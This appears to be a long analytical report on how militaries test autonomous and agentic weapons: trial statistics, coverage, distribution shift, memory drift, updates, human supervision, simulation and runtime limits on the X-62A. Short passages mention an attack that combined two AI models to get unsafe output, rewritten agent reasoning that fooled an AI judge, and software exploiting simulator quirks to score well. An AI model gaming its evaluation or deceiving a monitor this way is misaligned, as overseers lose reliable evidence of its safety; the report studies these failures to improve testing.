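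Suppose an assessor is already 90 percent sure that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. To become 95 percent sure, the assessor has to raise the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, a factor of about 2.1. For the other 10 percent, Zhao and colleagues make the most cautious assumption, that a car that misses its goal is only just worse than a human driver and so is very likely to get through the test without a death. Even so, 69 million miles without a death are enough, a quarter of what Kalra and Paddock require. An assessor who starts 10 percent sure has to raise the odds by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

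The same formula works for weapons. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 and the design goal is one in 100,000, an assessor who is 90 percent sure before testing that the weapon meets the goal needs about 755 clean trials, instead of the 2,995 required by the simpler calculation. An assessor who is 10 percent sure needs nearly 5,200. The 95 percent here is the assessor's own probability, after those trials, that the claim is true. In the simpler calculation, it means only that a weapon that fails more often than the limit allows would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time.

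A failure weakens a claim much more when the claim relies on prior confidence. For a stricter limit of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, an assessor who starts 90 percent sure needs roughly 186 million miles under the formula if nobody dies. After one death, Zhao and colleagues require 3.9 billion miles.

The method is sound, but the 90 percent starting figure needs its own justification. For a car, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a separate, simple safety mechanism, such as one that stops the car, and on how often similar mechanisms have proved faultless in long use. A new autonomous weapon has few predecessors with a long record, and none of them has been used against the next enemy. If the supplier chooses the starting figure, its optimism can cut the number of trials required by three quarters. An independent evaluator would need to set that figure or at least see the evidence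 behind it.

Testing is impractical for very strict targets, even with a good starting figure. Strigini recalls that when he and a colleague, Bev Littlewood, examined the claim that an airliner has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of an accident per hour, they found that the flying done before certification added almost nothing to people's prior confidence. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at Britain's defence research laboratory, that engineers can usefully quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

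### Nearly ten million combinations

Test coverage is the share of a system's possible operating conditions that its tests represent. Suppose ten factors affect the drone boat, including the light, the waves, the amount of jamming and the type of vessel it meets, and testers pick five levels of each. That gives 5^10, or 9,765,625, combinations. At one run every ten minutes, day and night, the testers would need 186 years to try them all. Real systems have more than ten factors. The Department of Defense guidebook lists nine or more for weather alone, then adds terrain, bystanders, friendly forces and the enemy, and puts the number of combinations at billions to trillions.

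Testers can cut the number of tests by changing many factors at once according to a plan, which statisticians call a designed experiment. Ten factors at two levels each give 1,024 combinations, but 12 runs are enough to estimate the average effect of every factor, because each run contributes to all ten estimates. This assumes that the factors do not interact much. For example, spray on the lens and a low sun might each do little harm alone but blind the camera together. An analyst with only 12 runs could miss the problem or attribute it to another factor, such as jamming.

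Another approach is to pair every level of each factor at least once with every level of every other factor. Two factors with five levels each have 25 joint settings, so this takes at least 25 runs. A standard design covers all 45 pairs among the ten factors in 50 runs, compared with the 9.8 million needed to test every combination. These runs can reveal the trouble with spray and low sun. But if the camera fails only when there is spray, a low sun and a skiff towing a net, the 50 runs have at most a 40 percent chance of including that combination. Covering every three-factor combination takes at least 125 runs, and every four-factor combination at least 625.

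Even a plan that covers every pair does not measure how often the boat will fail. It gives heavy jamming at dusk the same weight as light jamming at noon, although one may be much more common in the strait. Testers could correct for this if they knew how often each condition occurs. Sparrow and colleagues think these frequencies will probably be unknown for autonomous systems, even if no adversary changes them. They also doubt that designed experiments can guarantee adequate coverage of such complex software, though they accept that ordinary testing suits simple automation such as anti-lock brakes.

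The Department of Defense is more hopeful. Pentagon rules require statistical methods of test design, and the guidebook recommends running tests in sequence, so that testers can use the results of each batch to choose what to test next. This is a good way to find weak spots. But if testers keep returning to the conditions where the boat does badly, their raw failure count will overstate how often it fails in ordinary use, and a clean result will be weak evidence about conditions they never tested.

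### When a thousand trials count as one

The formula for a clean run also assumes that trials are independent, meaning that once the failure rate is known, the result of one trial doesn't help predict the next. Trials on a single range seldom meet that condition. Suppose testers fire 20 missiles over four days, five each day, and the seeker works unless there is haze. All five missiles fired on a given day then succeed or fail together. The testers have in effect carried out four trials, so a clean run puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 52.7 percent instead of 13.9. Most test series fall between these extremes, and testers can bring theirs closer to independence by spreading the shots over more days, places and crews.

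Moving a system to a new place raises a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death and will now operate in another. If the assessor is 99 percent sure that the second city is no more dangerous, the company still needs about 19 million miles there without a death. If the assessor is only 80 percent sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the car drove in the first city. A software update also makes it uncertain whether the results of earlier trials still apply.

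Identical software creates another kind of dependence. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same moment across a whole force. For example, two fleets might each have 100 drone boats guarding a strait, where each boat has one encounter a day. In the first fleet, each boat fails in one encounter in 100, independently of the others, so about one boat fails every day. In the second, a rare pattern of light on the water defeats the shared software one day in 100, and all the boats fail at once. Both fleets have the same average failure rate, but only the second could lose control of its strait in an afternoon because all its boats failed together.

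The second fleet is also more likely to pass its tests. A 20-day trial would produce 2,000 encounters, and there is an 82 percent chance that none would fall on a bad day. In that case, testers who treated the encounters as independent would claim a failure rate below 0.15 percent, when the true average is 1 percent. Adding boats would not make this claim more accurate, even though it would look stronger, because the testers need more days with different light.

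One possible remedy is to have several teams write the software separately, so that the versions contain different mistakes. Butler and Finelli examined this idea for aircraft, where three versions can vote on each answer. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, two will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. But programmers given the same problem tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

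Testing cannot easily determine whether a set of versions is independent enough. Butler and Finelli describe a system that would fail about three times in ten billion hours if its versions were independent, but actually fails once in ten million hours. Engineers could run it for 100 years and probably never see the versions fail together. Separate versions may still be worth having because they can prevent some shared failures, but engineers cannot multiply their failure rates together and treat the result as evidence.

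### Better than a human crew

Defenders of autonomous weapons can object that these standards are unfair, because human crews also shoot at the wrong vessels, especially when tired or frightened, and nobody requires them to complete 2,995 perfect trials. If a machine makes fewer such mistakes than the crew it replaces, insisting on near perfection could lead to more deaths. Comparing the machine with the crew is reasonable, but it requires more data, because testers have to measure how often both make mistakes.

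Suppose crews wrongly attack in one encounter in 100 and the machine in one in 200. Testers would need about 3,700 encounters for each to have an 80 percent chance of showing the difference at 95 percent confidence. If the machine's error rate were only 20 percent lower than the crews', they would need about 27,600 for each. Besides records of past shots, testers would need records of every encounter in which a crew rightly held its fire, and the true identity of every vessel, which investigators may never establish after a battle.

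This comparison is difficult even in road safety, where the necessary records exist. Waymo takes police crash reports and mileage from the counties where it operates and adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also corrects the injury figures because police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes. It cannot correct for the time of day, since the mileage data are annual averages. The conditions have to match closely, as the software engineer Thomas (2016) wrote in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, because a fleet that avoids dangerous roads will look safer than drivers who cannot avoid them.

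No comparable public record of decisions to fire appears to exist. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends judging autonomous systems against standards for human operators, but acknowledges that some tasks may have no relevant standards. In September 2025 the Pentagon was still developing tools for making that comparison.

The navy could create some of the data by putting crews and the drone boat through the same encounters. It would have to decide which crews to use, since the boat might beat an exhausted crew and lose to a rested one. The crews would also know they were in a trial, so they might make fewer errors than in battle, which would bias the comparison against the boat.

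A machine could have a lower error rate than human crews in a fair comparison and still not be safer overall. Identical copies of a program are more likely than separate crews to make the same mistake at the same time, although crews trained in the same way share some bad habits. Commanders may also use a machine more freely because they have no crew to lose. If it made half as many mistakes per encounter but commanders sent it into three times as many encounters, it would wrongly attack more vessels than the crews had.

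## Why test results for learning and agentic systems expire

Trials without failures support a claim about a system only while the system and its surroundings stay close to what the testers saw. For most conventional weapons, engineers can judge how much can change before the results no longer apply. This judgement is much harder when a system has learned its behaviour from data, and harder still when it keeps a memory or receives new software every week.

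### No theory between the test points

Older air-defence systems such as Aegis and Patriot follow fixed if-then rules. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), these systems have caused tragic accidents, but engineers could afterwards work out how the rules had led to them. A machine-learning model has no such rules to trace. Training adjusts its parameters, which can number hundreds of millions in a vision model, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Engineers who inspect those parameters cannot interpret most of them.

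The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a companion to its guidebook on autonomous systems, explains that testers can use physics to predict where an aircraft's performance is likely to change abruptly, such as near the speed of sound. For most machine learning, they have no theory that predicts where sudden changes will occur. A classifier that recognises a truck at 500 metres and at 1,000 metres may fail at 750 metres.

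Failures can also be scattered through ordinary conditions instead of lying at the extremes, where testers would look. Standard test plans assume performance changes smoothly between tested points, so they tend to make learned systems look more predictable than they are. The guidebook therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately.

A model's performance can drop without warning in conditions that its training data did not include. Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in drone and satellite imagery, was first trained on images of Afghanistan. ARI reports that it was of little use for following refugees in Ukraine after the Russian invasion until its training data included satellite images of Ukraine. A model can keep giving confident answers in unfamiliar conditions, so its operators may not notice that it has become unreliable.

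Light, weather and camera position also affect test results. *Why Domain Matters* (2026), a study of underwater object detection, found scores 4 to 5 points lower in dark images than in bright ones, and a larger gap between murky and clear water. According to *SULAND v2* (2026), few studies of camera-based landmine detection have tested detectors outside their training conditions, although soil, vegetation, shadows and season vary between minefields.

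### What camouflage did to a vehicle detector

Enemy camouflage is a harder case because the enemy chooses it. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) measured its effect at TNO, a Dutch research organisation that works on defence. They trained a detector on 360 photographs without camouflage to find and name 15 types of military vehicle. They then tested it on seven of those types, using 190 photographs of uncovered vehicles and 303 of vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, which is designed to defeat several kinds of sensor.

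The researchers used mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a detector both locates vehicles and names them correctly. The detector scored 86.6 on uncovered vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. The researchers then retrained it on a mix of real photographs and copies to which an image-editing model had added camouflage. The table gives averages over three training runs.

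| Test photographs | Trained without camouflage | Retrained with artificial camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| All camouflage | 56.8 | 69.9 |
| Foliage | 54.1 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| Multi-spectral | 75.4 | 70.9 |

Most of the photographs were close-ups in which a person could still see the vehicle clearly. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. The seven types include the German Leopard 2 tank and the Russian T-90, so mistaking one type for another could lead to a friendly vehicle being targeted.

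The size of the drop cannot be applied directly to fielded weapons, because Stein and colleagues tested one detector on a small set of internet pictures, and a military programme would probably have more training data and more sensors. A loss of 30 points also does not mean 30 percent more wrongful attacks. CNAS (2025), a Washington research organisation, warns that technical measures of a component may not track how well the whole system does its job. But testers who had only uncovered vehicles would have reported a score of 86.6 and missed the weakness.

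### Eight assumptions about the thing under test

A vehicle detector does the same job each time, labelling an image, while an agentic system receives a goal and works out the steps itself. It may choose what to look up, operate other programs, hand tasks to other agents and remember earlier work. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", but the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out operational testing for AI, excludes generative AI and therefore agents that run on language models.

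In their August 2026 study, Richard and colleagues asked whether established test methods suit agents in military command. They screened 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 test practices. They counted a practice only if the document made clear what was examined, at what stage and against what criterion. For each practice, they then identified the underlying assumptions about the system under test, and found eight in total.

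| Assumption | What testers take for granted | How an agent can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can sort possible actions into groups and try a sample from each. | It devises new combinations of actions to reach its goal. |
| Specifiable inputs | They know beforehand what information the system will receive. | It chooses its own sources during the mission. |
| Fixed connections | The linked databases, tools and platforms stay as tested. | New tools and agents join after the tests. |
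| Repeatability | Repeated runs are independent samples of one stable process. | Each step depends on the last, so small early differences grow. |
| Current evidence | Results hold until somebody declares a change. | Its memory alters its behaviour while the software version stays the same. |
| Stable objectives | The goal stays fixed from test design to the end of the mission. | It reorders its priorities as the situation changes. |
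| Composability | Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole. | One agent misreads what another has written. |
| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has the time and authority to stop it. | It acts too fast, or changes too often, for that person to follow. |

Some of these problems are easy to underestimate. If an agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time, and errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only 67 percent of the time. The study illustrates the problem of composability with an experiment in which an attacker combined two AI models and obtained unsafe output 43 percent of the time, although each model produced such output less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone.

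Richard and colleagues inferred most of the strain on the eight assumptions from how agents work, and did not test a command system. They accept that classified programmes may already have dealt with some of that strain. Their study is therefore good evidence that the published methods leave gaps, but it cannot show how often those gaps would cause a real system to fail.

### Two orders that look alike

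In one of the study's scenarios, an agent tracks which units are available and proposes new assignments to a commander. It proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes moving the screening unit, which watches for the enemy and protects the main attacking force from surprise. That move would take effect one hour before the attack and leave the force exposed when it is most vulnerable.

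A tester who sorts actions into groups puts the maintenance move and the dangerous order together because each reassigns one unit. The tester tries the maintenance move, finds nothing wrong, and marks the group as covered. The test was sound, but it provided no evidence about the dangerous order.

Finer groups would help only a little. The tester can list every unit and data feed, but the danger comes from how a move combines with its timing and with what other units are doing. The agent can also do whatever its software tools permit, including things no commander has authorised. Richard and colleagues conclude that somebody must first define the limits of the agent's authority. If only the commander may move a screening unit, for example, testers can focus on trying to make the agent break that rule.

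### A guess that becomes a fact

In another scenario, an agent maintains a shared picture of the sea for a group of warships. It combines radar, aircraft reports, submarine sonar and information from allies, and decides for itself which source to consult when something is unclear. Officers change watch every few hours, and each takes over the picture from the previous officer.

Suppose testers approved the agent after trials that each began with an empty memory. On its ninth day at sea, it detects a slow contact, infers that this is a fishing boat and stores the label. The officer on the next watch sees "fishing boat", with no sign that this was a guess. When an ambiguous radar return arrives later, the agent uses the stored label to interpret it and does not ask a nearby aircraft to check. By the third watch, everyone treats the guess as an observation.

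Nobody has installed new software, so no rule requires a retest. The configuration records correctly show an unchanged version, but the agent now behaves in a way the trials did not cover. Wiping its memory at each change of watch would restore the tested condition but also remove the continuity the navy wanted.

One better remedy is to have the agent label every stored item as observed or inferred and record its source, although Richard and colleagues find that developers seldom keep such records. Another is for testers to load the agent with memories from long missions, vary them while holding everything else constant, and compare the results with those of a copy without memory.

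### What survives an update

Deliberate updates are easier to notice, but they create a similar problem. If a programmer edits one rule, engineers can often show which functions depend on it and retest only those. But retraining can shift every parameter, so a retrained model is a different test article, the testers' term for the exact item they tested. Even repeating the training on the same data can produce a different model, according to the Department of Defense manual.

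Regression tests repeat earlier tests after a change to check that what used to work still does. The camouflage experiment shows how they can mislead. Retraining raised the detector's score on foliage by 20 points, while its score on multi-spectral camouflage fell by 4.5. The fall may be due to chance, since results varied about as much between training runs. But a regression test that used only uncovered vehicles would have missed both changes. A different training recipe raised the multi-spectral score to 79.8, but the overall score on camouflaged vehicles was 64.9 instead of 69.9.

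Old evidence can still count if someone explains why it still applies. Trials of the navy drone boat's hull and engine still apply after its classifier changes, as long as the new classifier does not make the boat manoeuvre differently. Testers can also reuse recorded images, but not the old scores. They run the images through both versions of the classifier and study every case where the outputs differ. This is inexpensive, but it covers only the classifier and the conditions in the archive. Developers must not see the images, or they may tune the model to them. The manual requires testers to withhold data for independent testing and suggests that they enlarge this set over time.

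Results from trials of the whole boat are the hardest to carry over to a new version. They count only to the extent that an assessor can justify believing the new version is no worse in any condition that matters. Much the same limit applies to a driverless car's test results when the car moves to a second city.

Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from civilian regulators. American medical-device makers can submit a change-control plan, which lets the regulator approve a limited range of future modifications in advance. The navy might approve retraining on new pictures of fishing boats, for example, but not adding a new class of target. Screening rules could state which evidence expires after each kind of change. Evaluators could also keep a frozen twin, an exact copy of the certified system, and feed it samples of live data to see how far the fielded system has diverged from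 it.

Full retesting cannot keep up with weekly releases. Suppose the navy wants to show, after each update, that the boat wrongly attacks in fewer than one encounter in 1,000. It would need 2,995 trials without a wrongful attack. At ten minutes each, these would take almost 21 days of continuous testing, and two newer versions would be out before they ended. A test unit with one day per version could run 144 trials, and even if the boat passed them all, testers could conclude only that the failure rate was below about 2.1 percent. Testers would need about 1,800 trials of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting, at 95 percent confidence, that an update had doubled the failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50.

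Connections between systems add to the work of testing. Schmidt and Guertin (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, describe an experiment in Project Overmatch, a navy networking effort. The navy sent out a new capability quickly by over-the-air update, but checking at scale that it worked with other systems was complex and slow. Both men once directed the Pentagon's operational test office, so they have some stake in arguing for more testing, but the mismatch in speed they describe follows from having to check one update against many systems.

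Test results would expire even if the software were frozen, because the enemy and the surroundings keep changing. A commander may have to choose between an old version tested at length against last year's jammers and a new one tested briefly against this year's, and the new one could well be safer. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from its developmental-test office, accepts that fixed configurations are "a thing of the past" and that testing has to continue after fielding. The office says it has no formally approved policy for this yet.

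### Testing the supervisor

A human supervisor can catch what the tests missed only if they understand what the system is doing, notice when it goes wrong, and have the authority and time to intervene. Richard and colleagues argue that an operator's presence does not guarantee any of this. In the research they review, more automation usually improves routine performance and often reduces workload, but people then notice failures later and recover from them less well. People also pay less attention as a system becomes more reliable. On-screen explanations can help, but they sometimes make people trust a wrong answer more.

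Evaluators can learn little from approval records about whether supervision works. Suppose the agent that assigns units makes 1,000 recommendations, ten of them wrong. An officer who catches every error approves 99% of the recommendations, and one who reads nothing approves 100%. Approvals also rise when the agent improves and when the officer stops checking, so Richard and colleagues want evaluators to record the rejections and the reasons for them.

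A more direct test is to plant known errors and count how many the officers catch. If they catch 29 out of 29, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that officers miss fewer than one in ten. But officers who meet an error every few minutes will be unusually alert. If testers plant only one error in every 500 recommendations, officers must review 14,500 recommendations to meet 29 errors, which takes 121 hours at two a minute. Testers also have to run the test at wartime pace, because in the study's scenario the agent sets the pace and officers have the least time per decision when the fighting is heaviest.

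To address time pressure, ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defence. It cites research suggesting that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation and gain little after seven. Part of that research is a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, so five seconds may be too short for an officer who has to identify a vessel from a poor image. ARI calls the delay a minimum and says that operators also need training and well-designed displays. Supervision by Patriot crews has already failed under this kind of pressure.

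The Department of Defense manual tells testers to examine whether users can predict a system's actions, recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. These test results also expire, because operators who have learned where one version makes mistakes may look for them in the wrong places after an update. Richard and colleagues name supervision as the largest gap in their work, since they did not assess which methods could provide the missing evidence.

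### Claims narrow enough to support

Richard and colleagues do not conclude that agents are untestable. They find that the public record cannot support a broad claim about how a whole system will behave, but that evaluators could support narrower claims as test methods mature. They emphasise four:

- **Bounded mission:** the agent is acceptable for a stated role under stated conditions.
- **Correct steps:** evaluators can recognise an unsafe or invalid plan even when the final answer looks acceptable.
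- **Enforceable constraints:** software checks high-consequence actions against precise rules before the agent carries them out.
- **Known variation:** evaluators know how much repeated runs normally differ, so they can tell a real change in behaviour from noise.

The study derives six more requirements. Two concern change in service. Evaluators must be able to trace a shift in behaviour to its cause, and before the mission suffers, a correction must reach every part of the system that relied on the error. The other four concern teams of agents. Testers have to establish confidence in the team as a whole, observe the messages between its members, trace a failure to its origin, and detect abilities or goals that appear only when the agents work together.

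The methods behind these claims vary in reliability. A carmaker can list the roads, weather and speeds a car is designed for, but a battlefield is much harder to describe in advance. Software can enforce a ban on moving a screening unit without approval, but not a general instruction to respect the commander's intent. Developers often use another AI model as a judge to check an agent's steps in bulk. In one experiment, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. Such judges can help evaluators decide which runs to examine, but Richard and colleagues consider them poorly suited to certification.

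The study proposes that, where evidence is missing, officials set conditions under which an approval expires and name someone responsible for the remaining risk. For the shared picture of the sea, an approval might cover 30 days in one strait with a fixed list of sensors, and require the agent to delete its inferences at every change of watch. If an ally's radar joined the network on day 12, the approval would lapse that day. The responsible officer would then have to order new tests, disconnect the radar, or accept the risk of using the agent without retesting it.

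## What simulation, runtime limits and staged fielding can show

If armed forces repeat live trials whenever the software, the sensors or the enemy changes, they will soon run out of days at sea. They therefore look for evidence that needs fewer live trials. They simulate battles, fit separate mechanisms that stop a system from leaving set bounds, and release its functions gradually so that they can collect data in service. All three methods still need some live trials, because testers have to check simulators, stopping distances and supervisors under real conditions.

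### Constructive, virtual and live trials

The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems classifies trials by how much of them is real. In a constructive simulation, computers simulate both the machines and the people. For the navy's drone boat, a program would generate the strait, the waves, the fishing vessels, the attackers and the officer ashore, and feed simulated camera and radar signals to the boat's own software. In a virtual simulation, real people operate simulated equipment, so a real officer at a console would supervise a simulated boat. A live trial uses a real boat and real people on the water.

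Constructive simulation is valuable mainly because it is fast. With 500 copies running in parallel, testers could finish in an hour the 2,995 encounters that would take almost 21 days at sea. Speeding up the clock inside each copy is riskier, because some autonomy software works properly only in real time. Virtual trials are slower because people take part in them, but they show whether an officer notices a bad decision and stops it.

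Testers can also mix the methods. They might send a real boat to sea while a computer adds 20 simulated attack craft to its sensor feed, which tests the hull and engine in real waves without endangering any attack craft crews. The guidebook recommends starting with mostly constructive trials and bringing in people and hardware as the system matures.

A mixed trial tests only the parts that are real. If the computer supplies each attacker as a finished track, with a position and a speed, the boat's camera never has to find it. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) propose a similar shortcut for aircraft in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a report from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon. When testers have no enemy fighter, they can fly an American F-35 and have the software relabel it as an enemy after the sensors have identified it. This is a good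 test of what the software does with the label "enemy fighter", but it doesn't test whether the sensors would have recognised a real one.

### How testers validate a simulator

Validation means checking that a simulator represents reality well enough for a stated use. Testers run the same encounters at sea and in the simulator, then compare the results. The Department of Defense guidebook tells them to compare the spread of results as well as the average.

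The spread matters because a simulation can nearly match the real boat's average detection distance and still understate how often it detects skiffs too late. For example, the real boat might detect skiffs at 900 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 100 metres, while the simulated boat averages 905 metres with a standard deviation of 40. If the boat needs 700 metres to react in time, and the distances follow a normal curve, the real boat detects a skiff too late about once in 44 encounters, and the simulated boat less than once in a million.

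Engineers can then correct the simulator and compare again. Some maintain a digital twin, a model kept matched to one machine by feeding it data from that machine's service. A twin of the drone boat could track how barnacles slow its turns over a season. It would be no better than any other simulator at predicting what an attacker will do, because the service data describe only the boat.

Ownership of the simulator matters too. The company that builds the boat probably trains its software in a simulator, and the software may learn to exploit that simulator's quirks, such as skiffs that always turn at the same rate. Exploiting them would raise the software's score in any test that used the same simulator. The guidebook recommends simulators that the government owns and that are independent of the developer's goals. It also warns that programmes may have to negotiate for access to the boat's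 software, because suppliers treat it as their property.

### No live data where the simulator matters most

Testers can validate a simulator only in conditions for which they have live data. For the drone boat, these are fairly calm water, permitted levels of jamming and hired crews. The navy wants the simulator for conditions it cannot test live because of safety rules and crowded airwaves, such as heavy jamming, determined attackers and frightened fishermen. To rely on the results, the navy has to assume that a simulator that is accurate on the range stays accurate in battle, which only a battle could confirm.

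Running more simulations does not reveal how often the boat fails against tactics that the simulation leaves out. A million simulated encounters might give a failure rate of one in 10,000 with very little statistical error. But if the enemy uses an unmodelled tactic in 5 percent of real encounters, and the boat fails in half of those, the true failure rate is at least 2.5 percent, or 250 times the simulated rate.

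The assumption is safer for a simulator's physics than for its model of enemy behaviour, because physical laws hold well beyond the tested range and testers have no such law for what an enemy crew will try next. In open air, for example, the power received from a jammer falls with the square of the distance, so a weak jammer one kilometre away has the same effect on a receiver as one 100 times stronger at ten kilometres. Testers can therefore check how a simulator treats strong jamming by placing a weak jammer close to the receiver.

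Simulated failures are also more useful than simulated successes. If the boat fires on a skiff in simulation, testers can recreate that encounter on the range and check whether the fault is real. Testers can learn from successes too, if they vary their assumptions about the enemy. If the boat passes against attackers moving at 40 knots but fails against attackers at 45, testers would gain more from better intelligence about the enemy's engines than from another million runs.

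### Learned control in a real fighter

An American flight programme shows what does and does not carry over when software moves from a simulator to a real aircraft. The X-62A, or VISTA, is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force has modified so that AI agents can fly it while pilots on board stand ready to take over. Many of the agents learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions in simulation and receiving a reward when the actions worked.

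The Air Force Research Laboratory describes 12 test flights in December 2022 in which AI agents flew the aircraft against simulated opponents. According to DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, the team had no major problems but found "some differences compared to simulation-based results". In 2023 the agents flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, and that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

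So the basic skill of flying the jet carried over. But the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, so the flights did not all test the same software. Outsiders can't judge how well the agents fought, because officials withheld the win-loss record on national security grounds, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*.

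Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes a case in which simulated performance did not carry over to real flight. The company's agents fought millions of simulated dogfights a day, and it expected them to kill the opponent in more than 90 percent of the matches they began on the offensive. In the air, pilots found that an agent closed in too aggressively to get a steady gunshot. Engineers added a rule that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target, and the company reports that the agent's precision and safety improved immediately. This is a supplier's account of its own product, but the company admits in it that the high simulated kill rate had not exposed the problem.

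The dogfights also left out a hard part of air combat, which is interpreting data from real sensors. Search, an Air Force test pilot, explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the AI received its data about the opponent from the opponent itself, as fewer than 100 numbers. Real sensors can produce megabits of data every second, some of it false. Search adds that the X-62A had not yet dealt with real sensors, electronic attack or uncooperative adversaries.

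In 2025 the Have Remy project examined the move from simulator to aircraft more directly. Students at the Air Force's Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin to train agents to dodge missiles. They used simple simulations with randomly varied conditions, hoping the real aircraft would fall within that variation. The magazine Aerospace America reports that at least five of dozens of agents reached the final half-dozen flights. They mostly rolled and weaved as expected, but once, to go left, an agent banked right and pushed the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats.

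Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points and calls the transfer to the real aircraft robust. That is plausible for the flying, but the missiles were simulated even during the flights, so the tests could not show that any of the manoeuvres would defeat a real missile.

During the Have Heat trials in April 2026, an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor on the X-62A to intercept a crewed T-38 jet. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that the AI locked onto the target itself, a task people had done in earlier tests.

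| Trials | Opponent or target | Source of the AI's data about it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Simulated aircraft | Simulation |
| Dogfights, 2023 | Crewed F-16 | The F-16 itself |
| Have Remy, 2025 | Simulated missile | Simulation |
| Have Heat, 2026 | Crewed T-38 | Infrared sensor on the X-62A |

Have Heat closed much of the gap that Search described, but the evidence is still thin. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) announced 27 intercepts in eight flights without giving the number of attempts. Even if every attempt succeeded and the attempts were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 10.5 percent. If the conditions of each flight determined the result of all its attempts, the limit would be 31 percent. The announcement also leaves open whether the T-38 tried to escape or to hide from the sensor. The Air Force is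 now fitting a new radar and expects to finish by the end of 2026. It plans to resume more elaborate tests in early 2027.

### A boundary the boat may not cross

Colonel James Valpiani, who then led the Test Pilot School, told reporters in April 2024 that there was no pathway for certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning. His pilots could fly such software anyway because the X-62A has a separate safety system that takes control from the AI if the AI breaks set limits. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said this system let engineers change an AI agent and fly it again within hours.

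Such a mechanism is called a runtime limit, and one has already saved a human pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

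Keeping the drone boat inside a patrol zone takes the same four parts. A monitor reads the boat's position, speed and heading many times a second. It compares them with a safe region, which contains every state from which the boat can still avoid crossing the boundary. While the boat is in this region, a switch passes the main software's commands to the engine and rudder. When the boat reaches its edge, the switch hands control to a fallback controller, a simple program that cuts the throttle and stops the boat.

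The safe region is smaller than the patrol zone, because a fast boat near the boundary is still inside the zone but can no longer stop in time. If the boat heads straight for the boundary at speed v, slows at a steady rate a, takes time t to react and may be wrong about its position by a distance e, the switch has to act at a distance of at least

d = v²/(2a) + vt + e

With braking of 1 metre per second squared, a one-second delay and a position error of 10 metres, d is 230 metres at a speed of 20 metres a second and 70 metres at 10 metres a second.

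Halting is a crude response, and in the middle of a fight it could be fatal. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a gentler method on the X-62A. The software repeatedly predicts whether the aircraft, if it began its escape manoeuvre now, would stay within every limit on the way and end in a condition it can hold safely, such as level flight. As the margin shrinks, the software mixes more of the escape manoeuvre into the pilot's commands instead of switching all at once.

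In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the software enforced limits on altitude, acceleration and where the aircraft could fly. The limits held even when the pilot tried to break them. A person was flying throughout, so the trials did not show how the software handles an AI agent's commands. In principle this should matter little, because the method does not depend on where the commands come from.

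### Why the limit is easier to verify than the boat

The main advantage of a runtime limit is that it works the same way whatever the source of the commands. The engineers who verify it need to know how the boat moves and how hard it can brake, but not why the main software issues a particular command. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification therefore gets no harder as the main software grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when that software changes. Most test results for a learning system no longer apply after the next update, but evidence about the limit can remain valid through weekly releases, provided that the hull, engine and sensors stay the same.

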